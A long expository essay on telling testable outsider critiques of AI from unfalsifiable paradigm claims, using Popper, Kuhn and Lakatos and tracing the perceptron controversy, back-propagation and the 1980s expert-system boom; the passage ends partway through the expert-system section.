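# Telling substantive outsider critiques of machine learning from unfalsifiable claims about its paradigm

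## What makes a critique an outsider's, and what makes a claim unfalsifiable

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It now dominates AI, as other approaches did before it. Each of those earlier approaches had critics who said the whole field was on the wrong track. Some of these critics identified a real limit years before the specialists accepted it. Others were wrong, and some made claims no result could contradict. The tools for telling these critiques apart come mostly from the philosophy of science, where philosophers have been asking what makes a theory testable for about a century.

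A claim is falsifiable if it rules out at least one observation that someone could in practice make. One example concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text: "No LLM will ever play a full game of chess without an illegal move, unless it calls on another program." A single such game would refute this claim. The claim "LLMs only imitate understanding, however well they perform" is unfalsifiable, because "however well they perform" means that no performance can count as evidence against it. The chess claim is not more likely to be true because it is falsifiable; it is rash, and may well be the false one of the two.

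### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider critique is an objection to a research field's methods or claims from someone without standing in its dominant approach. The critic may come from another discipline, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did when he attacked the AI of the 1960s, or from a rival school within the same discipline. Credentials alone do not determine standing. A computer science professor who has spent a career on logical rules is an outsider to neural networks, while a self-taught programmer who trains LLMs at a leading company is an insider. Standing also changes with time. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks in the 1970s, when most AI researchers considered them a dead end, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of work. Many researchers who worked on logical rules went from insiders to outsiders without changing their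 views.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made much the same distinction. Kuhn (1962) wrote that a scientific revolution may look like one only to the people whose own framework it upsets. Astronomers, for example, could accept the discovery of X-rays as one more fact.

Outsiders often go beyond criticizing a single system and make a paradigm claim, meaning a claim that a whole approach is bound to fail or succeed. "Neural networks will never reason" and "larger neural networks will get us to human-level intelligence" are both paradigm claims. "This model cannot do long division" is not, because it is about a single system.

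### Popper, Duhem, Kuhn and Lakatos

Karl Popper developed the criterion of falsifiability. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced it to Vienna in 1919, where he had worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained conduct by feelings of inferiority. Popper noticed that this explained equally well why one man drowns a child (he must prove that he dares commit the crime) and why another dies trying to save one (he must prove that he dares attempt the rescue). Einstein's theory of gravitation, unlike Adler's, could have been refuted by observation. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs might have shown no such shift. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. He also thought that a testable theory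 could later become untestable. Early Marxists made predictions that failed, and their followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. To guard against this, Popper wanted people to settle beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

A problem for Popper's criterion, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem had seen before Popper wrote, is that a failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, they need auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, and if the prediction fails, they can blame one of those instead. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination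 of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. People on both sides of arguments about LLMs also blame auxiliary assumptions. If a model fails a test, its defenders can blame the wording of the question or the size of the model, and if it passes, its critics can say that the answers were in the training data. Either explanation may be right, as with Neptune, or wrong, as with Vulcan, so someone has to check it.

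Kuhn doubted that scientists behave as Popper wanted. He argued that a mature science works within a paradigm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes as a set of shared beliefs, values, instruments and techniques, and in a narrower sense as the model solutions that researchers copy. Scientists treat a misfit between theory and observation as a puzzle for themselves to solve, and they abandon the paradigm only when they have another to replace it. *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), gives an example. For sixty years, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. Occasionally someone proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone listened. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law could stand and that the error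 was in the mathematics used to apply it. Those who wanted to change the law had found a real anomaly but misdiagnosed it, as critics of AI often do.

Imre Lakatos accepted much of Kuhn's history but rejected his conclusion that a change of paradigm resembles a religious conversion. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging whole research programmes over time. Each programme has a hard core that its adherents refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when something goes wrong. All programmes are revised in this way, but a progressive revision yields new predictions that come true, while a degenerating one only accommodates the failure. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, correctly calculated when a comet would return. Marxists, Lakatos said, had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break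 out in the most industrialised society, and when it broke out in backward Russia, they came up with an explanation afterwards.

This standard is fairer than Popper's to young ideas, but it takes much longer to reach a verdict. Lakatos allowed that a research programme may need decades before it succeeds, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its record is public. He also held that "there is no refutation without a better theory", which would disqualify any critic who offers only an objection. That seems too strict as a general rule, because a proof that a certain kind of program cannot compute a certain function holds even if the person who found it has no better program.

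### "Never", "eventually" and the choice of rival

One counterexample refutes a "never" claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer on the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." The next larger plane refuted this. An "eventually" claim can't be refuted this way. If someone claims that neural networks will eventually write great novels, no number of bad ones contradicts the claim, because a great one may come next year. A critic who says "never" therefore takes a greater logical risk than an enthusiast who says "eventually", and deserves some credit for it, provided that the critic doesn't add a word like "truly" or "really" that can disqualify any counterexample.

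An "eventually" claim can become testable if its author attaches a date or supplies a theory that predicts where to look and what will be found there. Chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted its properties, and they then found hafnium. Without a date or a theory, each year of failure only makes the claim slightly less likely.

Whether a claim is falsifiable also depends on which rival claim it is compared with. Suppose someone says that LLMs understand language and will therefore handle problems unlike any in their training data. If an opponent replies that LLMs don't understand language and will therefore fail at such problems, experiments can decide between the two views. But if the opponent replies that LLMs will handle the problems without understanding, because doing so doesn't require it, no test of performance can separate the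 views. A claim is falsifiable relative to a rival when the two make different predictions, so if no observation distinguishes them, neither side can hold that against the other. The dispute over whether the case for catastrophic danger from AI is unfalsifiable is partly about this point.

In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2007) applied a comparative idea of testing to the dispute over evolution and criticised the usual complaint that intelligent design is unfalsifiable. The NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, summarises his own objection in *Sober explains what is wrong with "intelligent design"*: nobody can test the bare claim that a designer crafted the vertebrate eye against the evolutionary explanation of it. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, argued that the limits Sober's general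 criterion places on auxiliary assumptions are partly redundant, partly unjustified and above all too weak. This is a serious problem for a definition of testability meant to cover every case, but it matters less to someone who wants to know where the predictions of two particular claims about LLMs differ.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. The claim that something will eventually happen is unfalsifiable, but its negation, that it will never happen, is falsifiable. Untestable claims are different. If no observation would count for or against a claim, then its negation is untestable too, because whatever counted against one would count for the other. If untestability were evidence of falsehood, it would be evidence against both, and one of them has to be true. Still, people often assert untestable claims with more confidence than is justified. Popper said that Freud and Adler had probably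 seen much of importance, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. He counted Empedocles' story of evolution by trial and error among the myths that anticipated later theories. An untestable critique of AI may likewise develop into a testable one.

### Four types of prediction, and how to extract one

Armstrong and colleagues brought these ideas to forecasts about AI. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types:

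- Timelines give a date for a milestone. Example: an AI will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in written conversation, by 2000.
- Scenarios say what follows if certain conditions hold. Example: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans say that a given course of action will reach a goal. Example: engineers can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
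- Issues and metastatements name a problem for some or all approaches, or say something about the field as a whole. Example: nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

Timelines are the easiest type of prediction to score, and people are bad at them. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Credentials made no visible difference, at least on this kind of question. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'.

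Paradigm claims mostly belong to the last two types, plans ("this approach will succeed") and metastatements ("this approach must fail"). Plans are especially prone to the Duhem-Quine problem because when one fails, its supporters can always blame poor execution or a lack of money.

Many critiques are not stated as predictions. For these, Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument, even if its author would disown that version. The reader first pins down the vague terms, then states what the argument rules out, without exaggerating it to absurdity or weakening it to make it safe, and then looks for unstated premises. The result is often much weaker than the original. Bruce Edmonds, for instance, argued that there can be no universal intelligence, based on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no method of search or learning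 beats all others across every possible problem. His argument still allows for a program that outdoes every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it does not show that AI is impossible and rules out almost nothing that people care about.

Extracting predictions from a critique does not always make it testable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines cannot match minds because no machine can recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that refers indirectly to itself and that a consistent formal system cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues extract from this the prediction that self-reference "will be a problem with advanced AIs". They do not say how large a problem or for which systems, and a defender of Lucas could find one in almost any program. From John Searle's argument that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, they extract,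 among other things, the prediction that philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning "may help" in designing better AIs. They score this prediction as correct, but no outcome could contradict it. Even if an extracted prediction fails, the critic can still defend the original argument, because the reader supplied the link between the two. Extraction is most useful when the critic can accept or reject the wording before the test.

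### The approaches in dispute

The disputes concern five approaches, some of which are parts of others. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. It dominated the field from soon after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, into the 1980s. SHRDLU, a symbolic program from the early 1970s, used symbols labelled "red" and "block", among others. Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections. It attracted wide attention with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s, lost favour around 1970 and revived in the mid-1980s. Expert systems, a commercial branch of symbolic AI, apply rules taken from human experts to a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. They boomed in the 1980s. Deep learning is connectionism with many layers of units, large amounts of data and fast chips. It took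 over the field after 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. LLMs are deep networks that learn to predict text, and developers usually train them further on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers. They reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and most paradigm claims about AI since then have been about them.

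## Scope: what the perceptron theorems proved and what was concluded from them

The first long dispute over connectionism concerned a machine called the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can and cannot do. Much of the field took it as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. That conclusion went far beyond the theorems' scope, which is the range of systems and conditions to which an argument or theorem applies. The theorems are correct, but they concern networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and the networks behind today's chatbots have many.

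### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) used papers from the time and interviews with many of the people involved to reconstruct the dispute that followed.

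The Mark 1, the perceptron that Rosenblatt's team built, had a "retina" of 400 input units. Fixed connections carried signals from the retina to 512 association units, each connected to up to 40 points. The association units sent signals to eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Each output unit added up the weights of the association units that were firing, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. The researchers trained the machine by showing it pictures and letting it adjust the weights after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training picture, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky didn't believe the theorem at first, but later accepted it.

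In July 1958, before the machine existed, Rosenblatt and ONR presented a simulation of it to the press. The simulated perceptron correctly classified squares as being on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant speech translation was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

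The demonstration was more modest than it sounded. As Olazaran explains, the perceptron judged two figures to be alike if they covered much the same part of the retina. It had learned only where the squares were, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, two of which he called "most baffling": separating a figure from its background, and recognising abstract relations such as one object being inside another. He also complained about the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

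### Exclusive-or

The simplest task that defeats a single unit is exclusive-or: given two inputs, each 0 or 1, answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two inputs and θ the threshold, so that the unit answers 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than θ. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
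- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The first and third conditions imply that w₂ is positive, so w₁ + w₂ > w₁ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find them.

One extra unit between input and output, called a hidden unit, removes the difficulty. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example in which both inputs connect directly to the output unit and to a hidden unit, all with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It then sends a signal with a weight of −2 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5.

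| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The proof that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or covers a unit connected directly to the two inputs. Rosenblatt's machine had association units in between, and if one of them fires only when both points are on, it does the job of the hidden unit in the table. The machine's real limits appear only with larger pictures. Yet people often say that Minsky and Papert showed that the perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and an online exhibit, Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, names this as one of the main flaws they found in Rosenblatt's design.

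### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture each association unit needs as input. A unit that takes input from the whole picture could compute the answer alone, making the rest of the machine unnecessary, so they studied perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small part. In their terms, a predicate is a yes-or-no question about the picture, and its order is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can answer it using units that each take input from at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. If a predicate's order stays the same as the picture grows, a perceptron can compute it by combining local information. If the order keeps growing, the units need input from more and more of the picture.

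Parity, or whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest possible order. On a retina of n points its order is n, so at least one unit has to take input from every point. To prove this, suppose that some perceptron of order k computes parity. Parity doesn't depend on where the black points are, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the retina gives a perceptron that still computes it. Its total now depends only on m, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. This polynomial is above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

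Connectedness is the question of whether all the black points belong to one object. Minsky and Papert showed that its order also grows without limit as the retina grows, and that on a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units need input from many hundreds of points each. Olazaran reproduces their simpler proof for perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small circle. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total whatever happens at the other end. If the perceptron is right about the first three figures, both amounts must be positive. With both changes the total is then higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or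 proof with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. For parity, it counts the points. For connectedness, it finds a black point, erases it along with everything joined to it, and checks whether anything is left. Minsky and Papert emphasized this comparison because such programs were the tools of symbolic AI.

### From the theorems to the verdict

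Concluding from these theorems that neural networks are a dead end requires two more premises, neither of which is a theorem. The first is that the tasks perceptrons fail at matter for intelligence, and the second is that networks with more adjustable layers are no better in practice.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, attacked the first premise in a 1970 review of the book. People can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and they can't easily tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Block wrote that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so a machine that shared these weaknesses would suit him well. This is a good answer on parity but a weaker one on connectedness, because Rosenblatt himself had called separating a figure from its background one of his two most baffling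 problems, and people do that all the time.

Minsky and Papert had little to offer on the second premise. They knew, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, that a network with enough hidden units can represent any mapping from inputs to outputs, but such networks lacked a training procedure as reliable as Rosenblatt's. Minsky and Papert discussed whether anyone would find one only in a short passage near the end of the book. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and considered it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks, or a profound reason why there could be none.

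Minsky and Papert presented the passage as intuition and invited others to test it, but readers treated it as though it had the same support as the theorems. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". The simple perceptron was only the first step in Rosenblatt's programme, and he was already studying networks with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer.

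Olazaran describes this as a case of interpretative flexibility, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for his view that scientists can always in principle interpret a result in more than one way. Minsky and Papert saw the limits of the single layer as a reason to abandon neural networks, while Rosenblatt and Block saw them as a reason to add layers. Olazaran argues that nothing about the book was compelling in itself, and that it ended the debate because its side had stronger allies in symbolic AI, the digital computer and the funding agencies. That seems right about the verdict on neural networks, but it goes too far as a description of the whole book, because Rosenblatt's side didn't dispute the theorems, only how much they mattered.

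### Why researchers left

The popular story that the book killed neural network research doesn't fit the dates well. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He also wrote that more layers would overcome these limits, but that nobody knew how to train the layers in between. Minsky published some of his objections in the same journal volume, and he had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Parts of the book also circulated before publication. *Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968) was an MIT memo that contained the page proofs of one chapter and replaced an earlier memo from March of that year.

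By the time *Perceptrons* came out, two of the three main American neural-network groups had already moved to other work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years on networks with two adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule for training them, and that this was his main reason for stopping. From about 1965 the group used its single-layer learning rule in antennas, and engineers elsewhere used it in modems and telephone echo cancellers, where it worked very well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same training problem around the same time, as its money was running out. It hired a student of Minsky's to teach its members the programming language LISP, and went on to build the robot Shakey using symbolic AI. Widrow later called the theorems in *Perceptrons* "pretty much irrelevant"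 because his own networks had been much more sophisticated, but he had been unable to train those networks.

Rosenblatt continued his work with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff, then at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could give projects about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA chose symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that, well before the book appeared, Rosenblatt had already failed to raise more money, and thought this was because he promised too little in applications. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment then required military research to show a direct military use. Rosenblatt, who had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War, never received a security clearance. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

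Concern about research funding was also one of the motives for the book. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get funds for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and to a belief that misguided practical projects were wasting money and effort. This motive doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but it gives readers a reason to look harder at any passage that moves from proof to recommendation.

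Some people think the hardware of the 1960s would have stopped neural networks in any case. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, said that even with more money "the means of implementation were not there". Papert disagreed, at least about the networks that revived the field in the 1980s. He wrote that those ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. If he was right, people didn't build them in 1970 because they lacked a training method. In a dissertation on learning in hidden units, Anderson (1986) likewise held that the difficulty of training many-layered networks had limited the use of connectionist systems in complex domains. This suggests that researchers who left the field did so less because of *Perceptrons* than because they couldn't train hidden layers. The book probably mattered more in the following decade, when it discouraged newcomers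 and gave funders a reason to stay away.

### The 1970s and the return in 1986

Neural network research never stopped altogether. Christoph von der Malsburg, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Grossberg and others continued it through the 1970s, often as a contribution to psychology or neuroscience. More of the researchers were in Europe and Japan than before. The specialist website 37steps reports that in pattern recognition, people who presented work on multilayer perceptrons faced critical questions for almost 25 years, and that engineers were glad to have a reason to avoid a complicated subject.

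In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. That absence is weak evidence when the competitors have lost their funding. The verdict that an approach isn't worth pursuing is also flawed as a scientific claim, because people who believe it run few of the experiments that could prove it wrong.

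The missing training method was back-propagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues described in a report in September 1985 and published more widely in 1986. They noted that David Parker had derived a similar rule independently and that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar one. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a weight by comparing a unit's output with the correct answer. This can't work for a hidden unit, because nobody has specified what its correct answer is. Back-propagation gets round this by passing the errors backwards through the network:

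1. The network computes its answer layer by layer. Its units respond smoothly to their inputs instead of switching on at a threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer.
2. Each output unit receives an error signal, which is the difference between the correct output and the actual one, multiplied by the slope of the unit's response at that point.
3. Each hidden unit receives an error signal from the units that it feeds. Their error signals, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, add up to a total, which is then multiplied by the hidden unit's own slope.
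4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit that receives the connection, multiplied by the output of the unit that sends it.

Repeating these steps many times adjusts the weights to reduce the network's total error. Unlike Rosenblatt's procedure, this method is not guaranteed to succeed, because the weights can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this apparently fatal problem hardly mattered in a wide variety of tasks. Minsky and Papert had thought that a powerful theorem might one day rescue many-layered networks, but a method that usually worked rescued them without a theorem guaranteeing its success.

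The revival was quick. By 1989 the new International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members, and ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, had approved a $33 million programme. A study that DARPA commissioned in 1987 and 1988 said the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem. The study's director was Widrow, whose own group had stopped working on neural networks several years before the book came out.

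Minsky and Papert's account of the book also changed after neural networks revived. In 1981 Minsky had said of the thousands of papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those", and his only regret was that it left nothing for students to do. Papert, writing after the revival, compared neural networks to Snow White and said that he and Minsky, who had supposedly set out to kill her, had wanted to understand her. More than half of the book consisted of findings in favour of perceptrons, he wrote, but AI researchers wanted a single mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they took a study of what one mechanism could do as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". This is a fair description of what the book proves, but it gives little weight to the word "sterile", which Minsky and Papert had used themselves.

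*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the proofs and arguments in detail. Olazaran argues that the official view, that Minsky and Papert had shown progress in neural networks to be impossible, was a product of the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. He also argues that after neural networks revived, people rewrote that history to suit the new situation.

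### The second lean period and 2012

Papert was unimpressed by the revival. In one well-known demonstration, a network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, which has only four cases. He wrote that all the demonstrations used toy problems and that nobody had shown the networks would still perform at a realistic size. He expected them to "scale very badly".

Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, said that small networks did little on small problems, but that DARPA believed "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance". He admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support this and called the programme a gamble. Papert agreed with him about the evidence and the lack of theory, but made the opposite prediction about bigger networks. Building those networks could therefore falsify either prediction, while little else in this dispute could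 be tested that way.

For a long time Papert seemed to be right. The machine learning researcher Léon Bottou first read *Perceptrons* in the late 1980s. In *Foreword*, a note on his introduction to a new edition of the book, Bottou (2017) recalls that neural network research then "died again" and came back two decades later as deep learning. In between, many researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which have a cleaner theory and no local minima.

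This period ended in 2012, when a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs assign photographs to a thousand categories. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it with back-propagation on more than a million labelled pictures, using fast graphics chips. Hardware was essential to this network, although it had probably not been the obstacle for the small networks of the 1980s. Larger networks have since done much better, so Papert's prediction about scale was wrong.

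Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems are still true, but they don't apply to deep networks, which don't meet their conditions. Bottou thought it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network research lacked in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably still lacked in 2017, than to ask whether their book had ended that research.

### The outsiders, and the promises

Who the outsiders were in this dispute depends on the date. Minsky had built one of the first neural network machines in 1951, according to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*. In the late 1950s no approach dominated, and everyone went to the same conferences. By 1963 the most important collection of early AI papers had left out neural networks on the grounds that their progress was "barely discernible". When *Perceptrons* appeared, Minsky was at the centre of the field, while Rosenblatt was working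 on a machine called Tobermory with few allies and little money. The book was therefore an insider's critique of an outsider's programme. In the late 1980s Minsky and Papert were criticising a fast-growing movement, though symbolic AI was still strong. Connectionists were out of favour again around 2000, and since 2012 they have been the mainstream. Always siding with the insiders would have meant being wrong about neural networks in 1969 and again in 2000.

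Rosenblatt's promises were no easier to refute than his critics' verdict that many-layered networks were sterile. He named abilities concrete enough to check, such as recognising faces and translating speech. But he gave no dates and attributed the abilities to "later" perceptrons of unspecified design, so no failure could have counted against him in the half century before neural networks did both. A single successful many-layered network would have refuted the critics' verdict, but Minsky and Papert didn't say how much a network would have to learn, or how fast, to count as a counterexample. When networks with hidden layers did begin to learn, Papert could still object that they learned slowly and only on toy problems.

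In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though he denied having said this. It is the only forecast in this history with a clear date, and the date passed without such a machine.

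## Claims of success that no failure could count against: the expert-system boom

The researchers who built symbolic AI had dismissed neural networks as a dead end. In the 1980s they made an equally broad claim for their own approach, that a program would become intelligent once people put enough knowledge into it. They were insiders with government money, paying customers and better evidence than Rosenblatt had in 1958, but some of them came to hold the claim in a form that no failure could contradict.

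### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules that specialists have supplied, and the inference engine is a general program that decides which rule to apply next. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Here is a simplified chain of rules in its style, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain:

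1. If the bacteria in the spinal fluid are round, lie in pairs and turn pink in the Gram test, they are meningococci (certainty 0.8).
2. If the bacteria are meningococci, penicillin is a suitable drug (certainty 0.9).
3. If penicillin is suitable and the patient is not allergic to it, recommend penicillin.

The engine starts with the question of what to recommend. Rule 3 gives an answer only if penicillin is suitable, so the engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, which leads it to rule 1. No rule establishes what the bacteria look like, so the program asks the doctor. If the answers match the conditions, the engine applies rules 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the certainty that penicillin is suitable is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the doctor asks for a reason, the program displays the rules it used.

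This method is called backward chaining. Other expert systems chain forwards, applying any rule whose conditions hold until the job is done. Neither method is complicated or specific to medicine, and an engineer can use the same engine for another subject by replacing the rules. This is why promoters of expert systems thought the systems' power came from the rules.

### What the promoters could point to

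MYCIN did well in an unusually careful test. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared it with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written which prescription or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

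| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so the test supports the claim that it prescribed about as well as specialists, but hardly that it prescribed better. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. Another limitation is that every patient had infectious meningitis, so the test could not show how MYCIN would treat a patient with something else.

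The commercial evidence came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker whose customers could choose from a wide range of components. Some orders lacked essential parts or included parts that would not work together, and DEC had tried and failed to check them with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for the job, called R1 and later XCON. Stephen Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that it had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the time he wrote. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC made the program an integral part of its manufacturing.

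### The knowledge principle and the Fifth Generation

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, drew a general lesson from them, which he and Douglas Lenat called the knowledge principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). It holds that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Their example was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build, which works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For one compound, the program had about 43 million candidate structures when it used only the geometry of three-dimensional space. Rules about chemical bonds reduced the number to 15 million, and rules for interpreting mass spectrometer data, along with some basic chemistry, reduced it to about 1 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left a single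 candidate.

At first the principle could be falsified by testing it against a rival. In the 1960s most AI researchers expected progress to come from better methods of reasoning. If they had been right, a program with better reasoning methods and few facts would have outperformed Dendral and MYCIN. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that the principle had once been a hypothesis that tests had yet to confirm or falsify. They also listed tasks to which it might not apply, such as perception and movement, and accepted that faster hardware alone might be enough to beat everyone at chess.

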